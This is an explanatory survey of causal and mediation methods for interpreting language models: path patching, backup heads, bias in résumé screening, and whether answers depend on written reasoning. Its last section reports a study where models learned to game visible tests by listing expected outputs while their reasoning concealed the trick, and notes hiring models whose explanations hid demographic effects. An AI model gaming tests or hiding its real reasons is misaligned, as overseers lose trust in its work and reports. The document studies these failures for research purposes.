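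Patching a whole head can give a very different result from path patching, because it also lets the outputs of every later head change. Path patching identified L9H6 as one of the three name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced L9H6's whole output with its baseline value, Y rose by 0.47. On that measure, the head ranked 142nd out of 144, among the most harmful in the model. Both measurements are correct. The head's direct effect favours the right name, but removing the head also changes what later heads do, and those changes raise Y by more than the loss of the direct effect lowers it.

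The name "path patching" also covers methods that don't freeze the other heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one such method and notes that it doesn't show that two heads communicate directly.

### From one connection to a complete path

The original method isolates the connection between two components, but not a complete path from input to output. The sender's output depends on every route into it, and in the fourth run the change to the receiver spreads along every route out of the receiver.

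Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

A = x + f₀(x)
Y = A + f₁(A)

The input x reaches Y by four paths. Writing the equations out with a separate copy of the input for each path gives:

Y = x₁ + f₀(x₂) + f₁(x₃ + f₀(x₄))

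Setting x₄ to its baseline value and leaving the other copies unchanged affects only the path through both layers. The layer f₀ then has two different outputs in the same calculation. This makes it a recanting witness, but the effect can still be computed in a network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect.

They used the method to test explanations of how a small two-layer model continues repeated text. The few paths in the standard explanation accounted for 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding other paths raised this to 73.5%.

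This kind of test shows whether a set of paths is sufficient, but a sufficient set may be incomplete. If a behaviour depended on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them would pass the test, and the rest would look irrelevant.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so researchers can't test them all. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), search for the important ones. For a path through components a, b and c, they calculate how a change at the start alters each component's output in turn:

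Δa = f_a(x'_a) − f_a(x_a)
Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)
Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here x_a, x_b and x_c are the components' inputs under treatment, and x'_a is a's input under the baseline. Each component receives its usual input plus the change that arrived along the path, so no other path contributes. Adding Δc to the final stream gives the path's effect on the output. The search starts at the output and extends paths backwards, dropping any whose effect is below a threshold.

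On the name task, IPE recovered 97.5% of the heads and other components in the known circuit, but only 47.6% of the connections. Brunello and colleagues also measured the average gap in performance between the whole model and circuits of different sizes. On GPT-2 this gap was 0.02, among the best results on a public benchmark. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 for randomly chosen circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect the search found too few connections in the larger model.

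### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues checked their work by disabling all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over baseline sentences. They expected the model to fail, but Y fell by only 5% because other heads started to supply the correct name. The team called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". McGrath and colleagues call this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect.

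Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

Backups make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and replaced all the others with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some choices of heads, Y differed between the two by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original Y, because the full model was still relying on something that the circuit lacked.

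The circuit did help them write sentences that the model gets wrong. It detects which name is repeated and predicts the other one, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" that repeats the correct name too. The model then ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John", the wrong name, this happened only 0.4% of the time. As they point out, someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

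### Noising and denoising the same heads

Patching one head at a time is the usual way to find important heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for every head in GPT-2 small, by both noising and denoising, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names in the baseline. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network.

| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
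|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring L9H9 in the baseline run raises Y by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing it from the treatment run lowers Y by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th.

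The signs of the denoising effect and the interaction reveal three patterns.

**Compensation.** Some heads, including L9H9, have a positive effect when restored alone but a negative interaction. They matter less when the rest of the network is also processing the treatment prompt, because other heads can make up for their loss. Noising therefore underrates them. Four of the backups, which Wang and colleagues had described as behaving like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

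**Dependence on other heads.** The induction head L5H5 has almost no effect when restored alone, but removing it causes a drop of 1.082. It helps locate the repeated name so that later heads avoid it. Restoring it alone does little because the sentence in the baseline run contains neither Mary nor John, so steering the name movers away from "John" can't lead them to "Mary". Denoising underrates heads of this kind, placing only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while noising places all nine there.

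Restoring either of the two negative name movers alone lowers Y, and removing either one from the intact model raises it. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong.

A researcher who used only one direction would therefore miss part of the circuit, and which part would depend on the direction. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average size.

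### Which heads depend on which

The interaction in the table compares one head with all the rest of the network together, so it doesn't show which other heads are involved. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed combinations of heads.

Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers, although a true backup should matter more once they are gone. The clearest changes were in other heads. The effect of the backup L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switched from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24).

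The negative name mover L10H7 changed from −1.25 to 0.27, a larger change than in any of the eight backup heads. So part of what looks like backup heads taking over is L10H7 no longer reducing the model's preference for the correct name.

Removing a whole group of heads can also have less effect than removing part of it. Removing the 26 heads in the circuit lowered Y by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

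The other 118 heads account for the difference. Removing them lowers Y by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises Y by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. A single score for these heads that ignores whether the circuit is present could not show both effects.

MLPs can interact in the same way as heads. In a separate task, GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing one early MLP lowered performance by 0.374 and removing another lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107. That is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, because each MLP partly made up for the loss of the other.

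### When the two directions agree

How much the choice of direction matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in both directions and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 with a baseline that swaps the two names in the sentence and 0.509 with one that uses three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15, so a head's rank in one direction was a poor guide to its rank in the other.

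They also prove a limit on how large the interaction can be. Let z be the residual stream just after the head has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the outcome that the rest of the network computes from z. Switching from baseline to treatment changes the head's contribution to z by δ_M, and changes everything else in z by δ_B. If z' is the baseline value, then:

Interaction = Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z' + δ_M) − Ψ(z' + δ_B) + Ψ(z')

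|Interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The interaction is at most the distance the head's output moves, times the distance the rest of the stream moves, times the maximum curvature of the later computation Ψ in the region between the four runs. The curvature ∇²Ψ measures how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. If Ψ is linear in that region, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. In the résumé screener with Y = A + M + 2AM, both distances are 1 and the curvature is 2, so the limit is 2, which equals the interaction we found.

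This explains why similar prompts give similar rankings. It also explains why Vig and colleagues, whose prompts differed in a single pronoun, found nearly equal effects in both directions and assumed there was no interaction.

Similar prompts are not always better, though. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in the baseline sentence, so both prompts contain a repetition to detect. Noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although it ranks one of them second when the baseline has unrelated names. Using unrelated names brings in more interaction, but it also reveals this part of the mechanism.

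The limit also reveals a weakness in a common test of circuit-finding methods. Researchers often try the methods on toy models whose correct circuits they already know. They build these models with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network that GPT-2 is). Tracr stores each of the program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of changing different variables usually just add up. Of 129 such models, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component or input. Noising and denoising agree in these models, so a method could do well on them and still misrank heads in GPT-2.

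### Sharing out the interaction

One way to handle interaction is to divide it among the paths involved. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) moves the input gradually from baseline to treatment and adds up each path's contribution to the change in the output along the way. These contributions sum exactly to the total effect.

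Their toy example is Y = a + b − ab, which is the OR gate described earlier when each input is 0 or 1. Each input gets a score of 0 from noising, 1 from denoising and 1/2 from the gradual method.

The method can also show why an active component has little net effect. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron whose downstream paths were individually strong but cancelled out. They applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not to GPT-2. A share of 1/2 also doesn't predict the effect of disabling one component. In the toy example, disabling one has no effect.

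### Pinning the backups

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also study what happens when a component is removed, but they stop other components from compensating. They illustrate the idea with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw.

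In a network, the components that stay fixed are called witnesses. The researchers patch a set of components M with baseline values and pin a set of later components W to the values they took in the treatment run:

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a))

If M is a single head and W contains every later head, this is essentially Wang and colleagues' path patching from that head to the output. But nobody knows in advance which heads should be held fixed, so the new method averages over many choices of W.

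Pinning reverses the ranking of the two groups of name movers. It raises the primary name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

Averaging over every possible set is too slow for large models, so the team built JuntaLearner, a program that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score for how likely that head is to be included. At each step, it draws several sets according to these scores, patches each one, and adjusts the scores to favour the sets whose removal lowers Y most. It can also pin some later heads at the same time.

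The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to one in GPT-2. A large set may include both a primary head and its backup, which exposes an effect that neither would show alone. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were merely in the same set.

The team compared methods on three models and five tasks, using three measures. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the circuit. "Faithfulness" is the share that remains when they remove everything else. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The scores below are averages weighted towards small circuits. MAttr is a recent competing method that learns which components to keep.

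| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

When each model uses a single setting, which is the fairer comparison, JuntaLearner is almost level with ordinary noising. The tuned version looks clearly better, but the team tuned it by picking the highest-scoring settings for each task and measure. Part of JuntaLearner's advantage on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, is speed. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, against 97 minutes for noising every head. On the two smaller models it was slower than noising.

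Pinning helped these scores less than its effect on the name movers might suggest. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. The single setting the team chose for each model pins no heads, so the results in the table's second row come from testing heads in sets. Training on shrinking sets did better than training on single heads for all three models.

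On MIB, the public benchmark that Brunello and colleagues also used, JuntaLearner's circuits beat MAttr's on kill and net, while MAttr's smaller circuits were more faithful. This fits how the two methods train, since MAttr removes everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner removes the circuit itself. A set of heads that can produce a behaviour may therefore be the wrong set to remove to stop it, because backups elsewhere could keep producing it.

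The main experiments in *Slaying the Hydra* cover only attention heads, and the paper does not establish why pinning helps in one model and hurts in the others. It suggests that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but does not investigate this.

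## Résumé screening: demographic bias inside language models

Vig and colleagues were the first to apply mediation analysis to language models, in a study of bias. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and traced GPT-2's shift from "she" toward "he".

Replacing about 4% of GPT-2 small's neurons at the word "nurse" with their values for "man" had as large an effect as replacing all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The test of attention heads used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a stereotyped reading continues with "was caring" and the opposite reading with "was screaming". Together, 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as all 144. The other heads also had effects, but many of these ran in the opposite direction and partly cancelled out.

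The neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, but replacing them all at once had an effect of 112.3, measured as a multiple of the original ratio of "he" to "she". Vig and colleagues attribute this to neurons reinforcing one another, but part of the gap may come from measuring effects on a ratio scale, because contributions that add in the logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. If ten neurons each double the ratio, their separate effects sum to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024.

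Vig and colleagues called path-specific effects a promising next step for finding the exact mechanisms behind such biases. Later research has moved from pronouns to hiring decisions and has tested several of the links between a name on a résumé and a decision, but not yet a complete path.

### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name and pronouns, so the difference in acceptance rates is the total effect of the race or gender these signal. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, from a one-line legal reminder to a long statement on fairness.

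With simple prompts, the open models tested had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to about 12 points. Candidates with Black-sounding names got interviews 45.5% of the time and those with White-sounding names 33.9%. The second rate is about 75% of the first, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

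GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when restricted to a yes-or-no answer. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first largely removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

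Older models could have the opposite bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, accepted candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often. None of the models released from July 2024 onward had a significant gap in that direction.

The wording of a job advertisement can also change which gender scores higher. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 on average and men 6.85. With words like "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11.

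In a separate test, Black candidates scored 1.29 points above White candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language, but only 0.09 points above them when it used phrases like "seamless cultural fit". Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the second wording as a penalty on non-White candidates, whose scores fell the most. White candidates still had the lowest average score with both wordings.

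The effect of race in a given model therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, so a test with one prompt may miss a gap that another would reveal.

### Colleges and written reasons

Removing names from résumés doesn't remove every clue to race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B both accepted candidates from the historically Black colleges at a rate 7.6 percentage points higher.

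A college can also signal things other than race, such as prestige. The researchers chose colleges of similar academic standing in the same two cities, but they acknowledge that this doesn't isolate race. Their best evidence comes from editing the models' activations, as described below.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written explanations, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name or pronouns. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams because of her long experience and leadership in the military. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. The explanations may still carry some of the demographic effect without mentioning race, since *Thought Branches*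 (2025) found that the sentences a model wrote could statistically account for 77.5% of that effect on average.

### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by changing the models' activations. Their method assumes that a model represents race roughly as a direction in the space of its activations, so that moving along the direction changes how strongly the activation signals one race or the other. The edit has four steps:

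1. At each layer, average the model's activations over prompts about White people, and separately over prompts about Black people. The prompts come from an artificial dataset of decisions such as hiring and lending, and not from the résumés.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry of the result by that entry's usual variation, then scale the whole to length 1. This gives the race direction u.
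3. Find where the two averages lie along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v' = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average along u is 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.7 to 2 and leaves its components at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers apply the edit at every layer and every word, and correct for gender in the same way. They chose the midpoint because setting the coordinate to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

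Averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Under a single instruction, gaps reached as much as 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, but by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. These are the interview rates with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions:

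| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |

If the edit only made race look neutral, we might expect both groups' acceptance rates to end up somewhere between the two original rates. That happened in Gemma-2 27B. In Gemma-3 12B, both ended up well above the higher original rate, and in Mistral both ended up slightly below the lower one. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. This is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, where the rate rose by 18.6 points for White candidates and by 8.5 points for Black candidates, who were already ahead. Equalising the rates didn't require raising both, so the edit must have changed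 something besides the gap.

### What the edit establishes

Let R be an activation's position along the race direction. The edit gives R the same value b whatever name is on the résumé, so the gap that remains is a controlled direct effect:

Y(a, b) − Y(a', b)

This effect is close to zero, so the name has little influence on the decision once R is held fixed. The same edit shrank the 7.6-point college gaps to about 2 points in Gemma-3 12B and 1 point in Mistral, and both gaps now slightly favour the mostly White colleges. The researchers did not use colleges to find the direction, so names and colleges probably affect the decision through something they share.

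The edit closes every route through R, so it is not path-specific. A model might use R to judge competence or to favour a group directly, and the edit blocks both without showing which one mattered. It also blocks uses that an employer might permit, such as using gender to work out whom "she" refers to in a résumé. If a model used race to correct for a biased credential, much as including race in the car-insurance formula removed an overcharge, the edit would remove that correction too. Which routes to forbid is a moral choice, as in college admissions, but this edit cannot block some routes and leave others open.

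The edit also does not block paths that bypass R. If a model favours a college for its prestige, and prestige has no component along the race direction, the edit does not remove that preference.

It is also uncertain what R represents, because the direction contains whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Names and colleges can both suggest social class or age as well as race, so the edit's success on both doesn't prove that race alone was responsible. The changed acceptance rates are another reason to suspect that the direction carries other information. Comparing the edit with similar edits along directions for class or age would help separate these explanations.

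### From race and gender to judged competence

One way race or gender could plausibly affect a hiring decision is through the model's estimate of how competent someone is. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such an estimate in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*

Each model's expertise vector e is the difference between its average activation over sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and its average over sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". An activation's position along e is its expertise score.

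They first used the expertise score on questions that people in 20 occupations might ask at work. Each question ended with a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They compared the score with the reading level of the model's answer, because they expected a model to write more complex text for someone it represents as an expert. Adding e to the activations raised the reading level.

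Changing only the demographic words shifted the expertise score inside the models. Gemma-2-2B, for example, had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income. Fuentes and Mueller call differences in the internal score representational bias and differences in the answers behavioural bias. A test of the answers alone would have missed most of the differences they found inside the models.

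They then steered the models during a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, by adding or subtracting a multiple of e. Hiring rates changed as follows:

| Model | Toward novice | Unsteered | Toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The vector may not represent expertise alone. It points in a similar direction to the researchers' vectors for several other qualities, such as adaptability and collaboration, and steering Llama-3-8B with those two also changed its hiring rate. Without steering, the candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, even though raising the score led to more hiring. A correlation between a representation and a decision can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of changing the representation.

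### A route that can carry bias may not be carrying it

Fuentes and Mueller found that demographic words can change the expertise score in the question-answering task, and that changing the expertise score can change a hiring decision in the hiring task. Because the two links were found in different tasks, they don't establish a single path from demographic words to hiring decisions.

In the hiring task, Gemma-2-2B's average expertise scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07, and its hiring rates from 46.8% to 50.5%. The paper's appendix reports no significant demographic differences in either quantity for any of the three models, which conflicts with a sentence in the main text saying that the representations affecting hiring do differ between groups. Based on the appendix's figures, the experiment shows that bias could affect hiring through the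 expertise score if names changed that score, but it gives no sign that they did.

The path may have no effect even when both links exist in the same task. Names might shift the score only for strong candidates, whom the model would accept anyway, while the decision might depend on the score only for borderline candidates. The job-search programme raised the same problem when the people who found work were not the people whose mood depended on it. Another route could cancel the effect, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 partly do.

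The intervention also probably moves activations further than a name would. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers set the steering strength at 5, which moves an activation by five times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests how adding a demographic signal to the model's activations at layer 24 affects 32 approved applications with White-sounding names. At a high enough strength, the signal turned every approval into a denial. The most effective signals came from layers 44 and 46, but in an ordinary run, information at those layers can't travel back to layer 24 within the same step. The experiment therefore shows that the signal can change the model's decisions, but not that the signal normally takes this route.

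A causal path from race or gender to a model's decisions can be a concern even if it has little effect in a simple test. The models Karvonen and Marks studied looked nearly fair until the prompt mentioned a real company. The researchers also looked inside the models for early signs of this bias. Models whose decisions in the simple test were affected by more race- and gender-related features seemed to show larger gaps in the realistic test. The researchers caution that they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

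### Locating a training stage

Another way to look for the source of a bias is to ask when a model acquires it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, and the résumés explicitly stated the candidates' gender, race and disability status.

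Because the candidates also differed in qualifications, the researchers estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the choice:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β·(difference in demographics) + δ·(difference in qualifications) + λ·(difference in position)

In the tuned models, β was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. The models therefore selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. With a 13% advantage, if a man and a woman are otherwise identical, the models choose the woman about 53% of the time.

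Human employers show a different pattern. In a large review of experiments with fictitious applications, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more.

Ten of the tuned models had a matching base model. Across these pairs, further training amplified the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by 152%. But the base models had barely responded to the résumés at all, and the weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. Dividing each demographic effect by the effect of a year of education shows how much of the change was specific to demographics:

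| Candidate | Effect before | Effect after | Before, in years of education | After, in years of education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Measured this way, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the penalty for disability shrank. The figures for the base models are rough because each is one small number divided by another. Still, they suggest that much of the amplification came from models becoming more responsive to everything in the résumé. The absolute effects matter to applicants because they determine who gets selected, but the relative effects are more useful for finding the cause.

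The comparison identifies the stage of training at which the gap grew, but not the path inside the model that produced it. Further training can change any of a network's weights, and so any of its structural equations. The gap could have grown because training strengthened the representation of gender, the link from gender to judged competence, or the link from either one to the decision. It could also have grown because the model learned to answer the question instead of choosing almost at random.

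Wang, Shen and Thaler offer two clues about what changed. The first comes from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Its safety data had 34% fewer examples advocating equality for disabled people than advocating gender equality, and 40% fewer than advocating racial equality. This might explain why disabled candidates fared worst, but testing it would require retraining the model on more balanced data.

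The second clue comes from the activations. At each layer of Olmo-3-32B, the researchers measured how much adding a demographic label moved the activation toward choosing that candidate, then compared the base and tuned versions. At the final layer, tuning shifted this measure by +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. But the researchers only read the activations and didn't replace any, so the differences at earlier layers may have no effect on the model's choice. The final layer directly produces that choice, so a difference there largely restates the behaviour.

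Some of the behavioural results are consistent with the demographic label affecting decisions through judged competence. The tuned models gave more credit for the same general skills when the candidate was female, Black or disabled, and imposed an extra penalty on women and disabled candidates who had no work experience. The label may change how a model interprets qualifications, but the same pattern could arise if the model assessed qualifications identically for everyone and combined them with the label only at the final decision.

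### The combined graph

*PopResume* (2026) applies path-specific effects to résumé scoring, using parts of the résumé as mediators. It separates the influence of demographics through job-related qualifications from their influence through other features that act as proxies. In some cases it finds a direct effect even when the résumé doesn't state the person's demographics. Such an effect must depend on something in the text, such as a name, so "direct" means only that the effect bypasses the listed mediators. The analysis doesn't cover what happens inside the model after it reads the text.

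Putting the studies together gives these possible routes inside a model:

name or college → represented attribute → decision
name or college → represented attribute → represented competence → decision
college → represented competence → decision

The represented attribute is the model's encoding of race or gender. The third route covers a college's reputation, which an employer may be happy for the model to use. The evidence for each arrow varies:

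| Arrow | Tested by intervention? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name → attribute | Yes, by changing demographic cues in the text | The activations differ, and this difference defines the race and gender directions |
| College → attribute | Indirectly | An edit built without using colleges shrinks the college gap |
| College → competence | No | None of these studies measured it |
| Attribute → competence | No | Demographic words change the expertise score in one task, but nobody edited the attribute to see whether the score changed |
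| Attribute → decision, by all routes | Yes, by editing activations | Most of the gap disappears |
| Competence → decision | Yes, by steering | Hiring rates change |

The two studies of internal interventions also used different models. Karvonen and Marks edited larger models that had a gap, while Fuentes and Mueller steered smaller ones that had no significant gap in the hiring task.

A direct test would use one model with a clear gap, such as Mistral with Meta's details. Let R be the represented attribute, K the represented competence and Y the score for offering an interview, and let a and a' be the two names. The researcher would first run the résumé with name a and save R. Next, they would run it with name a', insert the saved R, and record the resulting K. Finally, they would run it with a' again, inserting only that K. The effect of the route from name to attribute to competence to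 decision is:

Y(a', K(a', R(a))) − Y(a')

R takes one value when the model computes competence and another when it makes the decision, so it is a recanting witness. In a network, nested patching can supply both values. If the result were close to zero, the gap would have to come mainly from another route or from an interaction between routes, even if steering K can strongly change who gets hired.

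## Written reasoning: does the answer depend on it?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a mediator that people can read, and developers hope to use it to catch bad behaviour. That works only if the text reflects what led to the answer. The hiring models described above made different decisions depending on the candidate's name, but their explanations never mentioned race or gender.

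Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, produced a clearer failure by training small models to repair faulty programs. The reward depended only on tests that the models could see, so they learned to write programs that listed the expected output for each test. After ordinary training, their written reasoning almost never mentioned this trick. In one example, it discussed empty lists and error handling, and someone reading only that text would have noticed nothing wrong.

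### Two routes from prompt to answer

The prompt can affect the answer through the written reasoning. It can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still attend to the prompt while generating the answer.

Take a multiple-choice question, and let the treatment be the same question with a hint that an expert favours option B. The outcome Y is the probability that the model answers B. Suppose the model's reasoning always favours either B or C:

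| Prompt | Reasoning favours B | Answers B after reasoning for B | Answers B after reasoning for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Hint | 60% | 100% | 50% |

The model answers B 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. If it sees the hint but has the reasoning it would have written without the hint, it answers B in 20% + 80% × 50% = 60% of cases. The pure direct effect is therefore 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points, and the total indirect effect is 80 − 60 = 20 points. The interaction is −20 points, so the pure indirect effect is 20 − (−20) = 40 points.

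The direct effect leaves the reasoning exactly as it would have been without the hint, so nobody could detect this influence by reading the reasoning. The indirect effect changes the reasoning, but the changed reasoning might not mention the hint.

A language model samples its words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning, and these effects are therefore averages. To estimate the 60%, a researcher can collect many samples of reasoning written without the hint, put each one after the hinted prompt, and average the answers. The random draws behind the answer are separate from those behind the reasoning, so the researcher doesn't need the untestable cross-world assumption from the job-search study.

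A claim about one particular run is harder to establish. The researcher has to keep the random numbers fixed while changing the prompt, and the result depends on how the software turns those numbers into words, so two samplers with identical probabilities could produce different counterfactual reasoning. Always choosing the most probable word avoids this problem but gives only one piece of reasoning per prompt, which may be unrepresentative.

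### What each test estimates

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the reasoning as a mediator and defines the two effects by swapping either the problem or the reasoning. Other tests damage the reasoning or plant a hint. The table treats the original prompt as the baseline:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short or replaces it with dots | The effect of the text on the answer, for a fixed prompt |
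| Corruption | Puts a mistake in one step | The effect of that step, for a fixed prompt |
| Swapped reasoning | Keeps the prompt but inserts the reasoning written for another | The pure indirect effect |
| Swapped prompt | Keeps the reasoning but changes the prompt | The pure direct effect |
| Planted hint | Adds a hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions it | The total effect of the hint, and whether the text discloses it |

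Truncating or corrupting the written reasoning tests only the edge from reasoning to answer. It doesn't show whether a feature of the prompt, such as a name or a hint, affected the reasoning.

The tests can give very different results for the same model. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried several of them on Llama-3.1-8B with 500 easy science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 4.2% of the answers, but replacing it with counterfactual reasoning written by another model changed 96.2%. The model could usually answer from the question alone, yet it nearly always followed reasoning that led to a different answer. Changing the question and keeping the reasoning changed 35.8% of the answers.

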